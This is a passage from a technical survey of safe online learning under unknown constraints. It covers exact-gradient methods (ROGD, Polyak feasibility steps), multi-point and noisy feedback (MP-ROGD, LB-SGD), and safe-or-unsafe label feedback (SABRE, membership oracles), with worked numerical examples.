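The slack at the baseline is $\Gamma$ in both worlds, so knowing it does not help the learner tell them apart. The constraint values in the two worlds differ by at most $2\Gamma$ at every action, so the worlds become more alike as the slack shrinks. When the baseline is close to the limit, even a very gentle slope makes $z = 1$ unsafe, and a gentle slope is hard to detect.

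The learner must be safe with probability at least 3/4 in both worlds, so in world B it may go beyond $z = 1/2$ with probability at most 1/4. Each use of the quantum circuit can increase the difference between the probabilities of any event in the two worlds by at most $3\Gamma$. Over roughly the first $1/(12\Gamma)$ uses, this difference is at most 1/4, so in world A the learner goes beyond $z = 1/2$ with probability at most 1/2. Therefore, with probability at least 1/2, the learner in world A stays at or below $z = 1/2$ during all these uses, although $z = 1$ is safe there, and loses at least 1/4 per use.

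With a slack of 0.001, this lasts for 84 uses and the resulting loss is at least 21. With a slack of 0.0001, it lasts for 834 uses and the loss is at least 208. Ordinary noisy readings make the wait much longer, because detecting a difference of size $\Gamma$ takes on the order of $1/\Gamma^2$ readings, or a million for a slack of 0.001. Quantum access reduces this to the order of $1/\Gamma$ but cannot remove the wait. A single exact value would remove it, at least in this example, because at $z = 1/2$, which is safe in both worlds, the constraint value is $1/2 - \Gamma$ in world A and exactly $1/2$ in world B.

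## Exact gradients and multiple values for curved constraints, 2022 to 2025

A learner with exact readings has no noise to average out, so it does not need the statistical margins of the last two sections. But a curved constraint departs from its tangent as soon as the learner moves, so the learner can use a reading to certify only nearby actions as safe. How far away those actions can be depends on what the learner assumes about the curvature.

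### Two quadratics from one reading

In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback* (2024), Hutchinson and Alizadeh give the learner two numbers that bound the curvature. The constraint function $g$ is $L$-smooth, which means that its second derivative in any direction is at most $L$, and $M$-strongly convex, which means that it is at least $M$, with $M$ positive. ($L$ stood for the length of an action in earlier sections. Here it is a curvature.)

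The learner plays $x_t$ and sees $g(x_t)$ and $\nabla g(x_t)$. Along the straight line from $x_t$ to another action $y$, it knows where $g$ starts and how steeply, and it knows that the slope changes at a rate between $M$ and $L$. Let $h_t(y) = g(x_t) + \nabla g(x_t)^\top (y - x_t)$ be the value that the tangent at $x_t$ predicts for $y$. Integrating twice gives a lower and an upper bound on the true value:

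$$h_t(y) + \frac{M}{2}\|y - x_t\|^2 \;\le\; g(y) \;\le\; h_t(y) + \frac{L}{2}\|y - x_t\|^2 .$$

The pessimistic set contains every action $y$ whose upper bound is at most zero, so all its actions are certainly safe. The optimistic set contains every $y$ whose lower bound is at most zero, so it excludes only actions that are certainly unsafe. Each set is a ball intersected with the known action set, which makes it easy to compute with.

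Take $g(x) = x^2 - 1$, where an action $x$ is safe if $g(x) \le 0$. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, and the largest safe action is 1. Suppose the learner knows only that the second derivative lies between $M = 1$ and $L = 4$. At $x = 0$ it observes the value $-1$ and the gradient 0. The upper bound on $g(y)$ is $-1 + 2y^2$, so every action from 0 up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, is certainly safe. The lower bound on $g(y)$ is $-1 + y^2/2$, so actions up to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414, could be safe.

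If the learner then moves to the furthest action it has certified and takes another reading, the gap closes quickly.

| Action played | Certainly safe up to | Possibly safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.707 | 0.966 | 1.025 |
| 0.966 | 0.9994 | 1.0003 |

If the learner assumes an $L$ of 1, which is too low for this constraint, then at 0 it would certify actions up to 1.414 as safe and could break the limit on its next move. An $M$ that is too high doesn't add to this risk, but it makes the optimistic set too small, so the learner might never aim for the best action, which raises its regret.

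### Restrained online gradient descent

Hutchinson and Alizadeh's algorithm, restrained online gradient descent (ROGD), keeps a target $\tilde x_t$ alongside the action $x_t$ that it plays. The target takes an ordinary gradient step, projected onto the optimistic set $\mathcal{O}_t$, and the played action follows it:

$$\tilde x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{O}_t}\bigl[\tilde x_t - \eta \nabla f_t(x_t)\bigr], \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma_t(\tilde x_{t+1} - x_t),$$

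where $\gamma_t$ is the largest fraction between 0 and 1 that keeps $x_{t+1}$ in the pessimistic set. OSOCO, the algorithm for noisy values in the previous section, shrinks its targets toward the baseline. ROGD starts each move from the last action it played, which it knows to be safe.

The learner can always cover at least a fraction $M/L$ of the way to its target. To see why, write $v = \tilde x_{t+1} - x_t$ for the whole move. The target is in the optimistic set, so

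$$\nabla g(x_t)^\top v + \frac{M}{2}\|v\|^2 \le -g(x_t).$$

Now move only the fraction $\alpha = M/L$. The quadratic term in the upper bound becomes $\alpha^2 \tfrac{L}{2}\|v\|^2$, which equals $\alpha \tfrac{M}{2}\|v\|^2$, and the whole upper bound is

$$g(x_t) + \alpha\Bigl(\nabla g(x_t)^\top v + \frac{M}{2}\|v\|^2\Bigr) \le (1 - \alpha)\, g(x_t) \le 0 .$$

The last step holds because $x_t$ is safe. Shortening a move by a factor of $\alpha$ reduces its quadratic term by a factor of $\alpha^2$, and the extra factor of $\alpha$ makes up for the gap between $L$ and $M$.

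In the example, $M/L$ is one quarter. From 0 the learner does better than a quarter, since it can go half the way to 1.414. The bound is exact when the learner is on the limit and turns back. At $x = 1$ the value is 0 and the gradient is 2, so the actions from 0 to 1 are certainly safe and those from $-3$ to 1 are possibly safe. A learner going from 1 towards $-3$ could therefore go exactly a quarter of the way.

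The played action therefore cannot fall far behind. Let $\kappa = L/M$, let $G$ be the steepest slope of the losses, and let $D$ be the diameter of the action set. In each round the gradient step adds at most $\eta G$ to the distance between target and action, and the projection does not increase this distance, because $x_t$ lies in the optimistic set. The learner then covers at least $1/\kappa$ of it:

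$$\|\tilde x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}\| \le \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Bigr)\bigl(\|\tilde x_t - x_t\| + \eta G\bigr).$$

Both sequences start at the baseline, so the distance never exceeds $(\kappa - 1)\eta G$. Over $T$ rounds, lagging behind the target costs at most $(\kappa - 1)\eta G^2 T$. The target is running gradient descent on a set that contains the best safe action, which costs at most $D^2/(2\eta) + \eta G^2 T/2$. The total is

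$$R_T \le \Bigl(\kappa - \frac12\Bigr)\eta G^2 T + \frac{D^2}{2\eta},$$

and with $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ this equals $\kappa DG\sqrt{T}$, or $(L/M)DG\sqrt{T}$. A learner that knew the constraint would have the same bound without the factor $L/M$.

That step size is the usual one for a known constraint, but it does not minimize the bound. Dividing it by $\sqrt{2\kappa - 1}$ minimizes the bound, which becomes $\sqrt{2\kappa - 1}\,DG\sqrt{T}$. For $\kappa = 20$, the coefficient of $DG\sqrt{T}$ falls from 20 to 6.2. Since the learner already needs $L$ and $M$ to build its sets, it can choose this step size without further information.

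Suppose the loss is $-x$, the actions run from $-2$ to 2, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. ROGD's step is 0.04. Starting from 0, the learner reaches the limit after about 25 rounds, with a total regret of about 13. The theorem's bound is much larger, at 1,600, because it must also hold for losses that keep changing direction.

Unlike the bounds for noisy values, this one does not depend on the baseline's slack. The baseline can lie on the limit, because the gradient there gives the inward direction and the upper bound guarantees that a ball of actions on that side is safe.

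Hutchinson and Alizadeh tested ROGD on ten random problems in two dimensions, each with a quadratic constraint, for up to 50,000 rounds. They gave the learner only a range for the curvature, from 1 to 20. ROGD's average regret fell toward zero, and they found little difference between it and gradient descent with full knowledge of the constraint.

The method also extends to constraints that change, under restrictive conditions. The safe set may only grow, and the learner must see the *next* round's constraint value and gradient at its current action. Regret is then measured against each round's best action and is of order $\sqrt{T(P+1)}$, where $P$ is the total distance the best action moves between rounds. The learner must know $P$ beforehand to set its step size.

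The strong convexity assumption limits ROGD most. A linear constraint has $M = 0$, as does any constraint with a flat stretch, so progress toward the target is not guaranteed. The electricity grid limits in Chaudhary and Kalathil's work are linear. Several constraints at once are also a problem, because their maximum has corners and so is not smooth.

### Polyak feasibility steps

*Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2025) removes both curvature assumptions. The constraint only needs to be convex, and the learner sees its value $g_t$ and a subgradient $s_t$ at the played action, as in the primal-dual methods of 2012 to 2017. The learner can combine several constraints into one by taking their maximum.

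Each round has two steps. The learner first takes a gradient step on the loss, $y_t = x_t - \eta\nabla f_t(x_t)$, and then corrects it:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\left[\, y_t - \frac{\bigl[g_t + s_t^\top(y_t - x_t) + \rho\bigr]_+}{\|s_t\|^2}\, s_t \right].$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is a ball of radius $R$ that contains the safe set, and $\rho$ is a small tightening of the constraint. The term in brackets estimates the tightened constraint value at $y_t$ from the tangent at $x_t$, because the learner never plays $y_t$ and has no reading there. If the estimate is positive, the learner moves against the subgradient just far enough to bring the tangent to zero. Boris Polyak proposed this step-size rule in 1969 for minimizing a function without constraints.

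When x is a single number, the correction is Newton's method. Suppose the constraint is $x^2 - 1 \le 0$ and the learner is at 1.2, where the value is 0.44 and the slope is 2.4. Ignoring the loss and the tightening, one correction takes the learner to 1.0167 and a second to 1.0001. The learner approaches the limit of 1 but stays outside it, because the tangent of a convex function lies below the function and so reaches zero while the function is still positive. With a tightening of 0.005, the same two corrections take the learner to 1.0146 and then to 0.9976, which is safe.

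So the learner has no pessimistic set and does not certify actions one at a time. Its safety comes from keeping the gradient steps small compared with the tightening. Let $G_f$ and $G_g$ be the steepest slopes of the losses and the constraint, and let $\Delta_t$ be the distance from $x_t$ to the tightened safe set, where $g(x) \le -\rho$. A gradient step adds at most $\eta G_f$ to this distance, and a Polyak step multiplies it by at most

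$$q = \sqrt{1 - \sigma^2/G_g^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the length of the subgradients at points where $g(x) = -\epsilon$, a fixed level inside the limit. Mahdavi and colleagues used the same condition in 2012. The condition ensures that an action whose tightened constraint value is $z > 0$ is at most $z/\sigma$ from the tightened set, so the Polyak step shrinks that distance by a fixed factor.

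Together, $\Delta_{t+1} \le q\Delta_t + \eta G_f$. If the learner starts inside the tightened set, $\Delta_t$ never exceeds $\eta G_f/(1-q)$, and the true constraint value is at most $G_g\Delta_t - \rho$. Hutchinson and Alizadeh choose

$$\rho = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{(1-q)\,\epsilon}{G_f G_g\sqrt{T}},$$

which makes that bound exactly zero. Every action is then safe with certainty. The tightening moves the best action inward by at most $\rho/\sigma$, which costs at most $G_f\epsilon\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ over the game. The gradient steps also cost order $\sqrt{T}$, so the total regret is of that order.

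The learner has to know a first action $x_1$ with $g(x_1) \le -\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$. This requirement is weak when there are many rounds. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, for example, a slack of 0.005 is enough. The theorem also requires that an action with slack $\epsilon$ exists, but the learner doesn't need to know which action that is.

If the learner knows no strictly safe action, it can start anywhere in the ball with half the step size. It is then safe in every round after

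$$1 + \frac{2G_g^2}{\sigma^2}\log\frac{2G_g R\sqrt{T}}{\epsilon},$$

and regret stays of order $\sqrt{T}$. With the values from the paper's own experiment ($R = G_g = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.25$ and 20,000 rounds), that means from round 30 on. In long enough games the plain sum of the constraint values is also at most zero. A third version drops the tightening and allows violations of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round after an initial phase. In return, its regret bound matches that of gradient descent with a full projection.

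The weakness of the regret bound is its constants. When $\sigma$ is much smaller than $G_g$, the largest term grows like $G_g^3/(\sigma^2\epsilon)$. In the $x^2 - 1$ example with actions from $-2$ to 2, the steepest slope is 4, and $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives $\sigma = 1.41$. For 10,000 rounds, the theorem's step size is then 0.00008. A learner that starts at 0 with the loss $-x$ would need about 12,400 rounds to reach the limit. After 10,000 rounds it is at 0.81, with a regret of about 6,000, compared with 13 for ROGD. ROGD can take steps 500 times as long because it uses the assumed curvature to determine when a step is safe.

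The Polyak method also progresses slowly in the paper's experiment. The losses are $3\|x - v_t\|^2$, where $v_t$ is a random point in the unit square, and the safe set is a square that extends 0.51 from the origin along each axis. Hutchinson and Alizadeh ran 30 trials of up to 20,000 rounds against the primal-dual method of Yu and colleagues. The primal-dual method violated the constraint. The Polyak method never did, but it had higher regret because its actions approached the boundary gradually. Tightening the constraint for the primal-dual method removed most of the violation and raised its regret.

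This test is fairly gentle because the best fixed action, the average of the points $v_t$, is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, just inside the limit, so the constraint hardly binds. The experiments also use $G_f = \sqrt{2}$, although the slope of these losses can reach about 8.5 even at the origin. The steps were therefore longer than the theorem permits, so its guarantee does not cover these runs, even though they had no violations. With the correct $G_f$, the method would have been even slower.

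Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach had come close to per-round safety with the same feedback in 2023. According to Hutchinson and Alizadeh, the 2023 method keeps the violation in round $t$ to at most order $1/\sqrt{t}$, but it needs smooth constraints and a projection onto a polytope in every round. A Polyak step needs only a short formula and one reading, whereas methods built on separation oracles query several points per round. *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (July 2026) also uses Polyak corrections.

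### Differences in place of gradients

*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (2024) also considers smooth, strongly convex constraints, but the learner no longer observes gradients. As the first section described, the learner plays a central action $x_t$ and $d$ others, each a small step $\delta$ away along one axis. It estimates the gradients of both the loss and the constraint from differences in their values. Its loss for the round is the average over all $d+1$ actions. Hutchinson and Alizadeh call the algorithm multi-point ROGD, or MP-ROGD.

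The error of the estimate is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{d}\,L\delta$. Over a distance of at most $D$, this can change a predicted constraint value by at most

$$m = \tfrac12\sqrt{d}\,L\delta D .$$

MP-ROGD adds $m$ to the upper quadratic bound and subtracts it from the lower one, then proceeds like ROGD. In the $x^2 - 1$ example at 0, with $\delta = 0.001$ and $D = 4$, the two values are $-1$ and $-0.999999$, so the estimated slope is 0.001 instead of 0, and $m$ is 0.008. The learner can certify actions up to 0.704, compared with 0.707 when it sees the gradient.

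The extra actions must be safe too, so after each move the learner multiplies its central action by $1 - \alpha$, which pulls it toward the origin. If the baseline at the origin has slack $\epsilon$ and a safe ball of radius $r$ around it, convexity gives every central action a slack of at least $\alpha\epsilon$ and a safe ball of radius at least $\alpha r$. The slack leaves room for the margin $m$, and the ball keeps the $d$ neighboring actions safe as long as $\delta \le \alpha r$.

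Shrinking costs at most about $\alpha D$ in distance per round, so $\alpha$ can be of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The step $\delta$ is at most of order $1/T$, and because the readings are exact, making it smaller does no harm. A baseline with little slack forces the learner to use a smaller $\delta$ but does not increase the regret bound, which is

$$R_T \le 2DG\sqrt{d\Bigl(\frac{d}{4} + \kappa - 1\Bigr)T} + 1,$$

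or order $d\sqrt{T}$ when $\kappa$ is fixed.

The learner makes up for not seeing gradients mostly by playing $d$ additional actions each round. The factor $d$ in the bound comes instead from a loose step in the proof. Hutchinson and Alizadeh bound the length of the estimated loss gradient by $dG$, adding up $d$ components of size at most $G$. Their own error bound implies a much tighter limit. Since the true gradient has length at most $G$, the estimate has length at most $G + \tfrac12\sqrt{d}\,L\delta$, which is barely above $G$ for the tiny $\delta$ they prescribe.

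If we replace $dG$ with this bound and adjust the step sizes to match, the same proof gives regret of about $2DG\sqrt{(\kappa - 3/4)\,T}$, with no factor of $d$. For ten dimensions and $\kappa = 4$, the constant in front of $DG\sqrt{T}$ falls from 14.8 to 3.6. The paper does not prove a lower bound showing that the factor of $d$ is necessary.

In two-dimensional simulations of up to 50,000 rounds, MP-ROGD had clearly higher regret than a multi-point method that knew the constraint. Hutchinson and Alizadeh had found only a small gap for ROGD, and they suggest that safety adds more regret when the learner observes less of the constraint. The two papers used different test problems, so this comparison is only suggestive. ROGD also beat MP-ROGD when they ran both on the same problems, but ROGD's steps were twice as long because MP-ROGD's formula divides the step by $d$. Some of that gap may therefore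 come from the loose bound rather than the missing gradients.

### Noise and the logarithmic barrier

Everything so far in this section depends on exact readings. Noise makes differences over such small steps useless, so the learner has to use larger steps and average many readings, without getting too close to a limit it knows only approximately.

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022; journal version 2024) does this for smooth constraints that need not be convex. Its algorithm, LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), minimizes one fixed objective $f$ under constraints $g_1, \dots, g_m$, all of them unknown. It replaces the constrained problem with the minimization of

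$$B_\mu(x) = f(x) - \mu\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\bigl(-g_i(x)\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive weight. The logarithmic term rises to infinity at the limit, so following the slope of $B_\mu$ downhill pushes the learner away from the limit, and more strongly the closer it gets. For the objective $-x$ and the constraint $x^2 - 1 \le 0$, the minimum of $B_\mu$ is at 0.905 when $\mu = 0.1$ and at 0.990 when $\mu = 0.01$.

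The barrier alone does not guarantee safety, because a long step could jump over it. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step. Let $a_i = -g_i(x_t)$ be the current slack of constraint $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the size of its slope along the direction of the step. By the same quadratic upper bound that ROGD uses, a move of length $s$ raises $g_i$ by at most $\theta_i s + \tfrac{L}{2}s^2$. If

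$$s \le \frac{a_i}{2\theta_i + \sqrt{L a_i}} \quad\text{for every } i,$$

this increase is at most $a_i/2$. A step can then use up at most half of the remaining slack, so the learner never reaches the limit. In the example with $L = 4$, the learner can move at most 0.5 from 0, and at most 0.2 from there.

With noisy readings, the learner does not know $a_i$ and $\theta_i$. It averages several readings at each action and uses a lower confidence bound for the slack and an upper confidence bound for the slope. Every step is safe if these bounds hold in all rounds. The algorithm sets the bounds' failure probabilities so that their sum stays below a chosen limit. The learner must start from a known action with positive slack.

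With a barrier, noisy values require many readings because the barrier's slope contains $\nabla g_i$ divided by the slack. In the example, the slack at the minimum for $\mu = 0.1$ is 0.18. If each value has an error of 0.1, about 30 readings reduce the standard error of the barrier's push to 0.1. For $\mu = 0.01$ the slack is 0.02, and reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 255,000 readings. The number of readings per step grows like $1/\mu^4$, and the final accuracy $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\mu$, up to logarithms.

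The table gives the resulting orders, omitting constants and logarithms. For non-convex problems, $\varepsilon$ measures how close the learner is to a point where no permitted direction decreases the objective. For the other two kinds of problem, it is the gap between the final objective value and the best one.

| Problem | Steps | Readings per step, with gradients | Total readings, noisy values and gradients | Total readings, noisy values only |
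|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not convex | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^7$ |
| Convex | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^6$ |
| Strongly convex | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ |

Without gradients, a learner needs about $d^2$ times as many readings, but the power of $1/\varepsilon$ stays the same. In the convex case, a learner that sees noisy gradients could average them accurately enough with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ readings per step, but it needs $1/\varepsilon^4$ to measure the slack. A learner that sees only values estimates gradients from differences in random directions, which takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ readings. It takes these differences over a distance of order $\varepsilon$, short enough for the extra actions to be safe.

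For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the convex formula for learners that observe only values gives $10^{14}$ readings. The best lower bound the paper cites, which is for known constraints, would give $10^6$. To the authors' knowledge, there is no lower bound for unknown constraints. The orders also leave out a constant that gets much worse as the number of constraints, $m$, grows. The convergence proof guarantees that the slack stays above $c\mu$, but $c$ shrinks exponentially with $m$ and is at most $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for five constraints.

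In practice LB-SGD needs far fewer readings than these formulas suggest. On a quadratic problem with four dimensions and eight constraints, it made good progress within 200 readings, though the noise was only 0.001. It used fewer readings than a faster variant of SafeOpt, the Gaussian-process method from 2015, and ran in 0.8 seconds, compared with 212 for the variant. For non-convex problems, however, LB-SGD finds only a local minimum, while SafeOpt searches for the best reachable action. LB-SGD also trained a policy with about 588,400 parameters for a simulated robot. The readings came from a learned model of the environment, so their errors were biased and the safety theorem did not strictly apply.

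The counts in the table do not bound regret against changing losses. LB-SGD averages many readings at one action, and its analysis assumes they all come from the same objective. Even for a fixed convex loss, the counts imply only a weak regret bound. A learner could use about $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ and then play the result, for a total regret of order $1/\varepsilon^6 + \varepsilon T$. The best choice is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/7}$, which gives regret of order $T^{6/7}$.

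Sridharan and Yoo's general bound applies in principle to adversarial losses with curved constraints and noisy values, but using it requires finding a suitable rule for turning targets into safe actions. Hutchinson and Alizadeh leave open whether one or two exact values per round would be enough for a curved constraint. They suspect that with so few values the learner might have to accept a weaker kind of safety, such as satisfying the constraint in expectation.

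## Safe-or-unsafe labels, 2019 to 2026

An exact value has a sign and a size, but many sources of feedback supply only the sign. The owner of a cleaning robot can easily say that the stairs are off limits but would struggle to give a number for how unsafe they are. A program that trains a neural network stops when it runs out of memory, so nobody finds out how much more it would have requested.

Papers use "binary feedback" for three situations. The learner may see the true label of each action it plays. It may be able to ask for the true label of an action without playing it. Or the label may be random, with a probability that depends on the constraint value. A guarantee for one situation usually does not carry over to the others.

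### True labels at played actions

A learner that must be safe with certainty can play only actions that are safe under every constraint function it still considers possible. These actions form the pessimistic set. Because all of those functions predict the label "safe" for these actions, observing that label rules out none of the functions, and the pessimistic set never changes.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the constraint. Assumptions about shape can enlarge the set the learner starts with, but they cannot make the labels informative. Suppose the constraint is convex and the learner knows that the actions $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are safe. Every action in the triangle between them is then safe. The action $(0.6, 0.6)$ lies outside the triangle and could be unsafe, because the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ would exclude it while keeping all three known actions safe. A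 similar line exists for every action outside the triangle, so convexity lets the learner certify only the actions between known safe ones.

A bound on the constraint's slope can let the learner identify more safe actions, but only if it also knows the baseline's slack, which is how far the constraint value there is below zero. If the baseline's constraint value is at most $-0.2$ and the slope is at most 1, every action within 0.2 of the baseline is safe. When the learner plays an action at the edge of that region, it observes only the label "safe" and doesn't learn that action's slack, so it can't repeat the step from there.

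Tolerating a small risk hardly helps, even when the learner knows how likely each threshold is. In the dose example, suppose every threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the learner accepts a 1 percent chance of ever exceeding $\theta$. It can then raise the dose to 0.01. Raising it to 0.02 would carry a 2 percent chance of crossing $\theta$, even if the learner took tiny steps and checked the label after each one. For $\theta = 0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret is 4,900, compared with 5,000 if it accepts no risk.

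### Asking without acting

Bennett and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner ask about actions without taking them. The learner works in episodes of $H$ steps. At each step it observes a state, such as a camera image, and picks one of $A$ actions. Between episodes it can ask an expert about the safety of any action in any state it has visited. For example, a robot that stopped at the top of the stairs can later ask whether rolling forward would have been safe.

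The SABRE algorithm starts with a policy (a way of choosing actions) that is known to be safe and a class of candidate rules, each of which labels every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. After each batch of labels, it discards every candidate that conflicts with any of them. The remaining candidates may still disagree about some actions, and the disagreement region is the set of states where this happens. SABRE certifies a policy if every remaining candidate labels all the policy's actions as safe.

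The obvious method would be to pursue reward, switch to the known safe policy on reaching an unclear state, and ask about that state afterwards. Bennett and colleagues object that such a learner does nothing to shrink the disagreement region and has no control over how many questions it asks. SABRE instead goes looking for unclear states:

1. It fixes the set of policies that it can certify so far.
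2. It replaces the real reward with a reward of 1 for each visit to the disagreement region, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a certified policy that collects as much of this reward as possible.
3. It runs that policy for a batch of episodes, then asks the expert about every action in the visited states on which the candidates disagree.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times with the same set of policies, then returns to step 1.

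After $H$ passes through the cycle, SABRE maximizes the real reward over the policies it can now certify. It needs $H$ passes because some states can be reached only through others. The robot has to learn that the doorway is safe before it can look at the next room. After $h$ passes, SABRE knows nearly all the labels it needs for the first $h$ actions of any safe policy.

Every action is safe with certainty, during training and afterwards, provided that the true rule is among the candidates and the known safe policy really is safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. Up to logarithms, and leaving out constants that measure how complex the environment and the class of rules are, the counts are

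$$\text{episodes: } \frac{H^4}{\varepsilon} + H\, n\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{H^2}\right), \qquad \text{labels: } A\,H^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $n(\cdot)$ is the number of episodes the reinforcement learning algorithm needs for a given accuracy. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first term of the episode count by 100 but only triples the number of labels. Each batch of labels at least halves the chance that the policy meets an unclear state, until that chance is negligible, so later batches contain little to ask about.

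The $n$ term can be much larger than $H^4/\varepsilon$. In an environment with $S$ states, SABRE with a standard algorithm needs on the order of $H^8 S^4 A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while the same algorithm without safety needs $H^3 S^3 A/\varepsilon^2$.

SABRE has no regret bound. Its theorem bounds only the final policy's suboptimality, and the learner ignores the real reward while it explores. If the rewards come from a fixed distribution, one could run SABRE for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and use its policy for the rest of the $T$ episodes. The regret would be of order $1/\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon T$, which is of order $T^{2/3}$ for the best $\varepsilon$, the same rate as SO-PGD. SABRE's setting does not include adversarial losses.

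Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with five steps per episode, four actions and 21 underlying states. One path gives high reward but reveals little about safety, while another gives low reward but reveals a lot. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE first explored the low-reward path, then switched to a nearly optimal policy. It took no unsafe actions in any of five runs and requested safety labels for roughly 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary algorithm that ignored safety reached a similar reward sooner but took many unsafe actions. Bennett and colleagues designed the environment to favor this kind of exploration, so the test shows that the method works as intended but not how often real problems have this structure.

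In the two-cluster example from the first section, labels left far more uncertainty than noisy numbers did, but the set of observations was fixed. Labels may do better if the learner can choose its questions. Suppose that the labels so far place $\theta$ between 0.3 and 0.7 in the dose example. Six questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow it to less than 0.01. With noisy values and $\sigma = 0.1$, it takes 100 readings to bring the standard error down to 0.01. Numbers still have the advantage that the learner can extrapolate from them to states it has never seen. SABRE also needs to extrapolate, because the expert only labels states that the learner has visited.

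The method also depends heavily on the expert. A single wrong label can remove the true rule from the candidates, and after that the safety guarantee no longer holds.

### Membership and separation oracles

Projection-free online learning also uses labels for actions that nobody takes, but for a different reason. The learner can already test whether an action is in the safe set, but projecting onto the set takes too much computing time. *Projection-free Adaptive Regret with Membership Oracles* (2022) defines a membership oracle as a procedure that returns "yes" if a point is in the set and "no" otherwise. For a point outside the set, a separation oracle also returns a hyperplane that separates the point from the set. The learner can query any point, and a query outside the set uses only computing time.

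Mhammedi (2021), in *Efficient Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization with Membership Oracle*, showed how to get optimal regret in $T$ from such labels. His method replaces the usual projection with division by the gauge function,

$$\gamma(x) = \inf\{\lambda \ge 0 : x \in \lambda\,\mathcal{C}\},$$

the smallest factor by which one must scale the safe set $\mathcal{C}$ for it to contain $x$. If $\gamma(x) = 2$, then $x/2$ lies on the boundary. The method thus pulls actions back toward the origin, much as OSOCO shrinks its targets toward the baseline. It can find the boundary along a line by repeated halving, and 14 labels locate it to within $1/10{,}000$ of the line's length.

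The method then runs an ordinary online-learning algorithm on a ball around the set and adjusts the losses to account for the shrinking. This adjustment requires the slope of the gauge function, which the method estimates from further labels. Let $\kappa$ be the radius of a ball that contains the set divided by the radius of a ball inside the set.

| Queries per round | Regret |
|---|---|
| order $\log T$ membership queries | order $\kappa\sqrt{dT}$ |
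| order $d\log T$ membership queries | order $\kappa\sqrt{T}$ |
| order $\log T$ separation queries | order $\kappa\sqrt{T}$ |

Ignoring constant factors, that means 9 or 92 membership queries per round in ten dimensions over 10,000 rounds. For general convex sets, the best earlier methods optimized a linear function over the set once per round and had regret of order $T^{3/4}$.

Hutchinson and Alizadeh point out that these methods, unlike Polyak steps, query arbitrary points. Many of the queries in a halving search fall outside the set, so a learner that had to play each point to test it would repeatedly break the constraint.

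### Random labels

In Sridharan and Yoo's logistic example, the label is "unsafe" with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{g(x)}}{1 + e^{g(x)}} .$$

They assume constraint values between $-1$ and 1, so $p$, the probability of the label "unsafe", lies between 0.27 and 0.73. An action $x$ is safe if $g(x) \le 0$, whatever its label. An action exactly on the limit gets the label "unsafe" half the time, and even the safest possible action gets it more than a quarter of the time. Labels are wrong less often for actions further from the limit.

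Because the probability varies even among safe actions, a learner that stays safe can still learn from the labels. Online logistic regression predicts the constraint values well enough for the general method of Sridharan and Yoo, so their $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound for linear constraints also holds here. Neither SABRE nor the later method for random labels in reinforcement learning has a comparable bound.

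The order hides how little a single label contributes. Fisher information measures this: with $n$ observations that each have information $I$, the best estimate of an unknown number has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. For a noisy value with Gaussian error, $I = 1/\sigma^2$. For a logistic label, write $y = 1$ for "unsafe" and $y = 0$ for "safe". The logarithm of the label's probability is $yg - \log(1+e^g)$, and its derivative with respect to $g$ is $y - p$. The information is the variance of that derivative,

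$$I = p(1-p).$$

| Observation | Information about $g$ | Number needed to match one noisy value |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy value, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 100 | 1 |
| Label, $p = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 400 |
| Label, $p = 0.25$ | 0.19 | 533 |
| Label, $p = 0.01$ | 0.0099 | about 10,100 |

When $p = 0.01$, nearly every label is "safe", and a run of 100 labels contains no "unsafe" at all with probability 37 percent.

These ratios depend on how sharply the probability changes with the constraint value. If $p$ is a logistic function of $g/s$ for some scale $s$, the information becomes $p(1-p)/s^2$. For an action 0.5 inside the limit, the information is 0.24 when $s = 1$ and 0.66 when $s = 0.1$, so a somewhat sharper rule helps. When $s = 0.02$, the information drops to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ because the label is almost deterministic, and a safe learner again sees only "safe".

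### Staying safe for a whole episode

SABRE assumes that the learner always has a safe action available and knows which one it is. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) argue in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that this assumption is often false. For example, a driver going 100 km/h one meter from a brick wall has no safe action left. The learner therefore has to avoid reaching such states.

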